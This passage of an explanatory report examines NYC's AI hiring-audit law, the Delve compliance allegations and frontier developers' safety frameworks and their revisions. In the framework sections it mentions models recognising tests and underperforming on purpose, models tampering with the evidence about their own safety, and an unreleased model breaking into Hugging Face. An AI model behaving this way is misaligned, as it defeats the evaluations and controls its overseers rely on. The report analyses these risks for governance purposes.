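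In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 in each. If one ratio in 43 is low and the low ones fall at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one. The audits are not just a formality, since many employers published a number that could hurt them in court.

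The quality of the data is a bigger problem. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour nobody, so such an audit would make any tool look fair. Auditors may also pool real data from several employers that use the same tool, so an applicant who reads the audit on one employer's website often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer.

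Many applicants also decline to state their sex or ethnicity, and auditors left them out of the calculation in 83% of the audits. This can change the result substantially. Pellworth's corrected tool put forward 120 of 400 men and 81 of 300 women, for a ratio of 0.90. If another 100 applicants had not stated their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool had rejected, the true rate for women would be 81 out of 400, or about 20%, and the ratio would be 0.68.

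Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show how little a reader can conclude from a ratio of 0.90 when the auditor doesn't know which groups many of the applicants belong to, but neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

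Suppliers have noticed the same weakness. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability and coverage of demographic groups among the problems that other cities should fix before copying the law. The founder and the lead data scientist of Eticas.ai, which built software to automate these audits, wrote the paper.

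### Changes inside companies

Auditors are among the few outsiders who see how a company reacts to a bad result. Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief. Clients first insisted they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the result. Another said that clients who had shared little data gave full access once the first results pointed to a problem. Several interviewees thought the law had given companies a reason to adopt broader policies on responsible AI. One said the audit gave clients a single document about their AI system and a shared vocabulary for discussing it.

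The interviewees' accounts are evidence that companies changed their practices, but mostly in how they shared data, documented AI systems and talked about them. The accounts contain much less about repairs to the systems themselves. The interviewees also had a financial interest in reporting change, because many sell advice alongside audits, and two said that advice pays better.

The interviews also revealed some poor practice. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's dataset that gave excellent results, but that the firm would never do so. A client with no data on gender assumed that half of its applicants were women. Some employers had one of their own departments carry out the audit and called it independent.

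The clearest change in practice is that some employers stopped using AI to hire, which the city may not have wanted. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, described this reaction in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One company told Wright's team that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Applicants at these companies gain only if human recruiters choose more fairly than the software did, and no law requires a bias audit of recruiters. Some of Schulman's clients worried that they would go back to recruiting through alumni networks and word of mouth and see a less diverse set of candidates.

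### How the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. It told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints. Rejected applicants rarely know whether software played a part in the decision, let alone whether the law covered it, so they are unlikely to complain.

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. State auditors called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of those calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. The hotline advised one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The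 lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The department had chosen the companies from lists of published audits that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so its review could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

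In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations that the state auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement, which would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting Group, because it sells bias audits. If the department keeps its promises, employers' published audits should improve, but an employer that declares itself exempt will still run little risk.

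The law has influenced other states, though they have not always copied it. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut drew on it for rules that start in October 2027 but left out the bias audit. Employers there will have to tell applicants and employees about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. If someone sues for discrimination, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test. Ignoring a bad result would look worse in court than not testing, so employers also have a reason to fix what they find, but a cautious employer may prefer not to test.

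### The accusations against Delve

The case of Delve gives some reason to doubt that business customers check compliance documents more carefully than a city department does, even though they lose money if a supplier's certificate is worthless. Delve, one of the startups on the longer of the two investment lists, automates the paperwork for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, a standard for information security. The accusations against it therefore concern security reports, not AI audits, but suppliers sell compliance with AI standards in much the same way.

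Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal*, for Inc. magazine, that an anonymous writer published a long article on 18 March 2026 accusing Delve of faking compliance. The article, *Delve* (Deepdelver, 2026), alleges that the company invented evidence and told clients they were fully compliant while skipping major requirements. It also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms approved them without checking. According to Asplund, Delve allegedly produced 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports.

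Many small software companies rent the same cloud services and adopt the same template policies, so honest reports about them would share a lot of text, and similarity alone doesn't prove fraud. The more serious allegation is that no independent party had tested whether each company followed those policies, which would mean Delve's customers paid for documents without receiving an audit.

Delve denies the anonymous accusation against it. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* describes the video and blog post in which chief executive Karun Kaushik and chief operating officer Selin Kocalar responded in April 2026. They said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign. They also said the posts accusing Delve mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out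 of context, and that every compliance platform uses policy templates. Kaushik apologised to customers, saying Delve "grew too fast" and had fallen short of its own standard. The company offered free repeat audits and security tests, and said it had a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, cut ties with it.

The consequences have also reached companies not accused of wrongdoing. Asplund wrote that affected customers needed to redo their certifications. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certificates may be legally liable if the certificates are flawed. Those companies had a strong reason to look closely at the reports, but Chio, who runs the software firm Coverbase, argues that buyers seldom do and that purchasing departments demand a SOC 2 report, receive it and move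 on. A supplier that needs a report by the date of the sale will be tempted by whoever can deliver one fastest.

### Comparing buyers with non-buyers

Surveys that compare companies with and without governance software can be badly misleading about whether the software works, because the companies that buy it were different before they bought it.

Companies that buy compliance software could govern AI better than those that don't even if the software had no effect, because companies with their own risk teams may be more likely to buy it. In a hypothetical survey of 100 buyers and 100 non-buyers, 80 of the buyers have a risk team, compared with 20 of the non-buyers. If 70% of companies with a team and 10% of those without one govern AI well, whether or not they buy the software, the survey would find that 58 buyers govern AI well, compared with 22 non-buyers. A supplier could then truthfully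 advertise that its customers were more than twice as likely to govern AI well.

Survey answers can add a second bias, because the person rating how effective a company's AI governance is may be the one who chose the software. A good score would then measure that person's confidence, and perhaps some change in practice, but not whether the company's AI harms fewer people.

Comparing companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness. Companies seek the certificate mainly when customers ask for it, so certified firms are more likely to sell AI to demanding buyers. A more convincing study would follow the same companies before and after they adopt a programme and count outcomes that matter to the people affected, such as wrongful rejections or upheld complaints.

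New York City's yearly audits could in principle allow before-and-after comparisons. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could find a 2024 counterpart for 13 of them. Some of the newer reports seemed to reuse data from the earlier period, while others used new data or a mixture. Without a version number for the tool, a reader can't tell whether a better ratio came from better software. Even a reliable rise in the ratio would show only that selection rates had moved closer together, not that the tool was rejecting fewer qualified people. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

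New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Such a study addresses harm more directly than a count of published audits does.

### Reaching systems and firms that regulators miss

The strongest argument for these services is that they can uncover AI systems that managers didn't know about. In *Deloitte survey exposes compliance gaps*, Prickett (2026) reports that a third of employees admitted to using generative AI at work without approval, and the true share may be higher because some may not have admitted it. Managers can't set rules for AI use they don't know about, so an inventory that reveals it changes what they can do even before anyone writes a policy.

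How much an inventory reveals depends on how the company compiles it. New York City's government keeps a yearly list of its own algorithmic tools and relies on each agency to report what it uses. A state review in August 2026 found the list still incomplete, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its March edition had documented a record number of tools. Both can be true, and officials know about more systems than they would without the list. A governance platform's automatic search has the advantage of not depending on people to remember or admit what they use.

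Customers can also put pressure on companies that a regulator can't reach. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, partly because the city has no power over software makers based elsewhere. Even so, five of the first 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found came from software makers, which had no duty to publish anything. Their customers needed audits, and a maker that already had one was presumably easier to buy from. Auditors also obtained data that software makers would have preferred not to share, because employers paying for the tools asked for it. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a client's supplier before it handed over the data.

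Contracts can also fill the largest gap in Local Law 144, which does not require repairs however low a tool's ratio falls. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to make suppliers agree to support audits and give notice when a tool changes. An employer that buys Pellworth's software could go further and require Pellworth to report how many applicants are missing from each calculation and to repair the tool whenever a ratio falls below 0.80.

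## What do the leading developers' safety frameworks promise?

Frontier developers build their safety frameworks from if-then rules. The developer promises that if tests show a model has a particular dangerous ability, it will put safeguards in place before releasing the model, and sometimes before developing it further. A contract that obliges Pellworth to repair its tool whenever a ratio falls below 0.80 contains the same kind of rule, but an employer with that contract can take Pellworth to court. A frontier developer writes the rule for itself, runs most of the tests and judges whether the results call for action.

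### From one company's policy to twelve

METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed if-then rules in 2023. Experts disagreed about how soon AI might help someone build a biological weapon, and companies had little reason to pay for precautions against something that might be ten years away. An if-then rule avoids that disagreement because a company can promise the precautions now and pay for most of them only if AI develops that ability.

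Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

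A few days later, South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have signed since. Each signatory promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them.

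METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. At least eight of the 20 signatories therefore had not published one.

The twelve frameworks differ in what they cover. All of them describe safeguards for released models and explain how the company will update the framework. METR found capability thresholds in nine, but none in those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Nine companies describe conditions for halting a release, and eight describe conditions for halting development. Cohere writes mostly about everyday harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination, and much less about catastrophe.

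### Gemini 4 Argon and the risk of cyberattacks

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. It trained the model to find, verify and fix software flaws on its own, and used it to discover a flaw in healthcare software that exposed patients' personal information to hackers, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. A criminal could use the same skill to break into hospitals' computer systems, so Argon is a good example for showing how a safety framework applies to a model.

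Google DeepMind first works out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm. In a cyberattack, for example, a criminal group might find an unknown flaw in hospital software, write a program that exploits it and lock the records of thousands of patients. The company then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for this to happen, and calls that set a "critical capability level", its name for a capability threshold.

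The wording of a threshold determines when the safeguards begin. OpenAI sets its highest cybersecurity threshold far above the ability to find some flaws, which every coding model has. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September 2026.

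Developers then test the model. They might give it copies of real programs with known flaws and see how many it can exploit. The hard part is *elicitation*, which means finding out what the model can do when somebody tries hard. Suppose the model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a particular break-in. A tester who lets it try once will most likely see it fail, but an attacker who lets it try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). By METR's count, seven of the twelve frameworks address elicitation. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, including repeated attempts.

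Models can also notice that they are taking a test and behave differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses this evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that evaluation awareness is much higher in Argon and that its effect on the results is unclear.

Mowshowitz writes that Google's summary of its frontier safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". Developers now often face this result, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. The tester may not have tried hard enough. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for AI research with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. A company can't apply an if-then rule mechanically when the "if" is uncertain, so somebody there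 has to decide whether to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Google's safeguards for a model such as Argon are meant to prevent customers from misusing it and thieves from copying its *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. To prevent misuse, Google trains the model to refuse certain requests, checks requests and responses while people use it, monitors accounts after launch, and closes those that break the rules. A thief who has the weights can run the model without Google's filters and retrain it not to refuse.

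Developers often describe the second kind of protection on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND, where step 2 should stop ordinary professional hackers and step 4 should stop most operations by the leading state services. The newsletter Frontier Risk reports in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+" in April 2026, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The change should make theft by a criminal group harder, but the new standard is well short of what RAND recommends for defending against a determined state.

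Google then decided to limit Argon at first to trusted cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Program, who could use it to repair software before attackers had access to the model. Google planned to open the model next to paying developers and subscribers, and later to everyone, while it improved its filters. Finally, it published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, which covers the tests, the company's conclusions and the work of outside testers.

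### The texts in force in December 2026

Developers revise their frameworks often, so older descriptions can be misleading. Anthropic is on its ninth version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind is on its fourth, published in April.

OpenAI still works under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first set out in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still citing the April 2025 text on 1 September. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet new laws in California and the EU, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

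| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that sabotages its users; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
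| Thresholds | Two for weapons, one for each other danger | "High" and "Critical" for each danger | Critical capability levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Internal use | Risk reports must cover the riskiest internal models | Security controls from High; further safeguards from Critical | Reviews extend to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior managers, with advice from a staff safety group | Internal governance bodies |
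| What outsiders see | Risk report every three to six months; progress on safety goals | Findings with major releases | Model card and safety report with major releases |

The most surprising entry, in the row on dangers, is that Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that an earlier version of its framework covered. If Anthropic had built Argon, its framework would not have required it to compare the model's hacking skills with any threshold. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles other concerns in other ways, such as through its rules for users. A developer may therefore still address a danger that its framework omits, but outsiders have no published threshold to check it against.

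#### Similar thresholds, different baselines

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons look similar. The lower threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use such weapons. OpenAI's High threshold also concerns novices and known threats, and both companies have a higher threshold for help with new kinds of weapon.

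The developers also have to choose a baseline to compare a model with. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help from tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 used a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed as technology improves. In December 2025, Meta's thresholds depended on how far a model would *uniquely* enable a threat, wording under which a rival's model may count as part of the baseline.

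Suppose 100 people with basic skills attempt a difficult cyberattack. Two succeed with the tools of 2021, 20 with a rival company's model and 22 with the new one. The new model therefore adds 20 successes compared with the 2021 tools, but only two compared with the rival's model. There is a reasonable argument for the second comparison, since holding back a model prevents little harm if attackers can already use one that is almost as good. But if every company reasons this way, models can collectively become far more dangerous without any one of them crossing its threshold.

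#### How Anthropic defines automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a precise threshold. The worry is that AI systems that do the research could speed up AI progress so much that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

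"Doubling" here means two years' progress in one. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined gain is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold increase in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without AI's help and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

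Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026 after discussions raised the possibility of progress staying steady only because AI researchers were making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as a shortage of chips. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since steady progress might continue. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one judgment concerns a single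 model and the other the company's research as a whole.

Whether the company or one of its models has crossed this threshold matters for Anthropic's other promises. Some of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross the threshold. One is a promise to obtain an outside review of a risk report when the public version omits important information. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, the text doesn't make clear whether that promise applies.

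#### What happens once a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use the model, or steal it, to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about RAND's step 4. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It plans to launch ambitious research projects on security, log and analyse all critical work on developing its AI, test its models' behaviour for signs of dangerous goals and publish the results.

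Anthropic turns some of these plans into dated goals in a public "Frontier Safety Roadmap". One goal was for its staff and software to become, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its biological-weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays for such discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with the discoveries outsiders made between April and September. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments. Readers can still check whether it met a date, which most frameworks don't allow.

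OpenAI's text reads more like a commitment. The company promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risk. For Critical, the promise also covers development, whether or not the company plans a release. The strength of both promises depends on the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the April 2025 update, praises the document's clearer structure but concludes that it isn't much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI could visibly break a promise to use a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests, but it decides for itself whether it has reduced a risk sufficiently.

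Pausing is the most expensive safeguard for developers, and their promises to pause are conditional. Anthropic dropped its original pause commitment in February 2026, and OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

#### Models that the public can't use

A framework that covered only releases would miss some of the most dangerous situations. Developers use new models internally before customers see them, sometimes for months. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model. An unreleased model can also do damage if it has access to a developer's code and has goals its makers did not intend (*misalignment*). Anthropic is particularly concerned about models that influence how the company trains their successors or that tamper with the evidence about their own safety.

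Anthropic requires its risk reports to cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it finds that an internal model poses such risks. This deadline gives outsiders some warning, but Anthropic can use the model in the meantime.

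OpenAI promises security controls during development for models that reach High, and more safeguards at that stage for those that reach Critical. The critique of OpenAI's April 2025 text welcomed its prominent treatment of misalignment in internal use, which the earlier version had covered in a single sentence, but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) extended its pre-release reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models that reach its highest levels for AI research.

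#### Who decides, and what outsiders see

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough are employees of the company that will sell it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve the risk report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic also lets employees report violations anonymously and promises to investigate.

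OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, approves the descriptions of each danger and advises senior managers, who make the decisions. Google added a section on governance in version 3.1 of its framework. Frontier Risk calls the section thin and notes that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic publishes the most about its reasoning between releases. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment as numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outside experts can challenge each claim separately, which is much harder with a statement that a model "satisfied required launch thresholds". Anthropic removes some details from the public version, but since July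 it has promised to disclose where it has done so and to show the complete report to at least 200 employees.

#### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI had narrower frameworks when METR compared them in December 2025. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not automated research or loss of control over AI. It was fairly strict about the dangers it did cover, since Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

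The framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covered malicious use and loss of control and, unlike most developers' frameworks, relied heavily on scores from standard tests. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a word such as "sufficiently", but test scores measure danger only roughly, and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test. METR found nothing in xAI's text about when to halt development, how often to test or how to make sure that tests bring out a model's full ability. The company also wrote that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which commits it to very little.

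### Scores from SaferAI

SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

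Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks and what the company discloses | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: which safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
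| Identification: how the company finds dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a developer could score well on a framework it ignores, or badly on a vague one despite testing its models carefully. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgment. Anthropic and Google have since replaced their frameworks, so their scores describe documents no longer in force. OpenAI has not changed its framework.

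Several weaknesses appeared in nearly every framework. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet, because they test for a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and hacking. The measures against loss of control were mostly plans for research.

No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. In aviation, designers must make a catastrophic failure unlikely enough to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers instead use terms like "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk, and two honest people could apply those terms to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

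Most companies also left themselves discretion over their most important decisions. They wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who could veto a release. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on the role of internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies for improving their risk management than to outsiders who want to hold them to account.

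One objection is that aviation and nuclear power are too strict a standard. Those industries learned to manage risk over decades, largely by investigating accidents, and they have records from which they can estimate how often parts fail. Nobody has such records for catastrophes caused by AI. A developer that promised to keep the risk below one in a million a year would have no good way to show that it had done so, and might mislead people with a precise guess. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Anthropic similarly explains in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which tests and safeguards a future model will need.

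Judging by the scores, the objection is strong for some criteria and weak for others. In risk analysis, even a company that combined every best practice would score only 39%. That is what one would expect if the science were missing, so a low score there is poor evidence of carelessness. In governance, a company that combined the best practices, each already in use at one or more AI companies, would score 75%, while the typical company scores 20%. A developer does not need better science to appoint a risk officer, give its internal auditors a role or name the person who may stop a release.

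## Why have developers rewritten their promises?

A frontier developer can rewrite its safety framework on its own, whereas Pellworth needs its customer's consent to loosen a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks in ways that weaken their promises to hold models back, though each also added something useful.

Anthropic has given the longest explanation. It argues that one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals carry on, and that a burdensome promise tempts a company to misjudge its own models. If restraint works only when every developer practises it, developers should want laws that bind them all, but their record of supporting such laws is mixed.

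### The main revisions

| Text and date | What the company removed or loosened | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Fixed rules for testing | Threshold for automated AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion as a tracked danger | Competitor clause; safeguards against misalignment in internal use |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Implied promise to pause; some duties on future security | Risk reports; Frontier Safety Roadmap; promises that depend on rivals |
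| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Definition of automated research based on progress in 2018–2024 | Definition based on the cost of replacing researchers and on how far AI speeds up progress |

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a danger, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The highest level covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category because, it argued, persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. Its terms of service now restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and it watches for violations after release, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society must also respond to persuasive AI but denies that this excuses OpenAI. The framework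 no longer obliges the company to test a model's persuasiveness before release, and the terms of service matter only once somebody has broken them and OpenAI has noticed.

OpenAI also said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger. It had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium", but that limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

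The competitor clause, which matters more, lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The public admission is the only condition outsiders could easily check. The condition about overall risk is easy to meet once a dangerous rival model is on sale, for the same reason that a new model looks harmless when the baseline already includes its competitors.

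OpenAI announced another rewrite on 18 August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its Astra model approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needed an approach covering training as well as release.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new text by early December. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. The main new practice is the *safety case*, a structured argument about a model's risks, backed by evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches customers.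 OpenAI's practices therefore now go further than its published promises, and a reader of its current framework can't tell which of the new measures the company would feel obliged to keep.

Anthropic has revised its policy more often. In October 2024 it replaced specific testing rules, such as a sixfold safety margin, with more general ones. In May 2025 it activated the third of its AI Safety Levels and decided that this level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question depended little on theft by employees.

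Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed language implying that it would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Security at roughly RAND's Security Level 4 became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped a requirement to explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable for models able to do an entry-level researcher's job. It kept the safeguards that were already in place.

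GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that Anthropic's default safeguards have changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. When competitors are careless, both policies could lead to the same safeguards, but only the old policy would have required Anthropic to invoke an exception.

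### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. A footnote to the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. METR's 2023 proposal had recommended such an exception, provided the company told its staff, its board and the authorities that it was no longer developing AI safely.

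Many readers still took the promise as binding, with good reason, since Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies and later led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He regrets that people came to treat the first policy as a "sacred cow", because he had always expected to revise it.

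Williams and Freund understand why some people now doubt Anthropic's newer promises too. In July 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Gallagher recalls this prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critique for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to developers' safety policies. A voluntary promise can make a law seem less urgent, in which case the company benefits from making the promise and may lose little by withdrawing it.

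### A game with two companies

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

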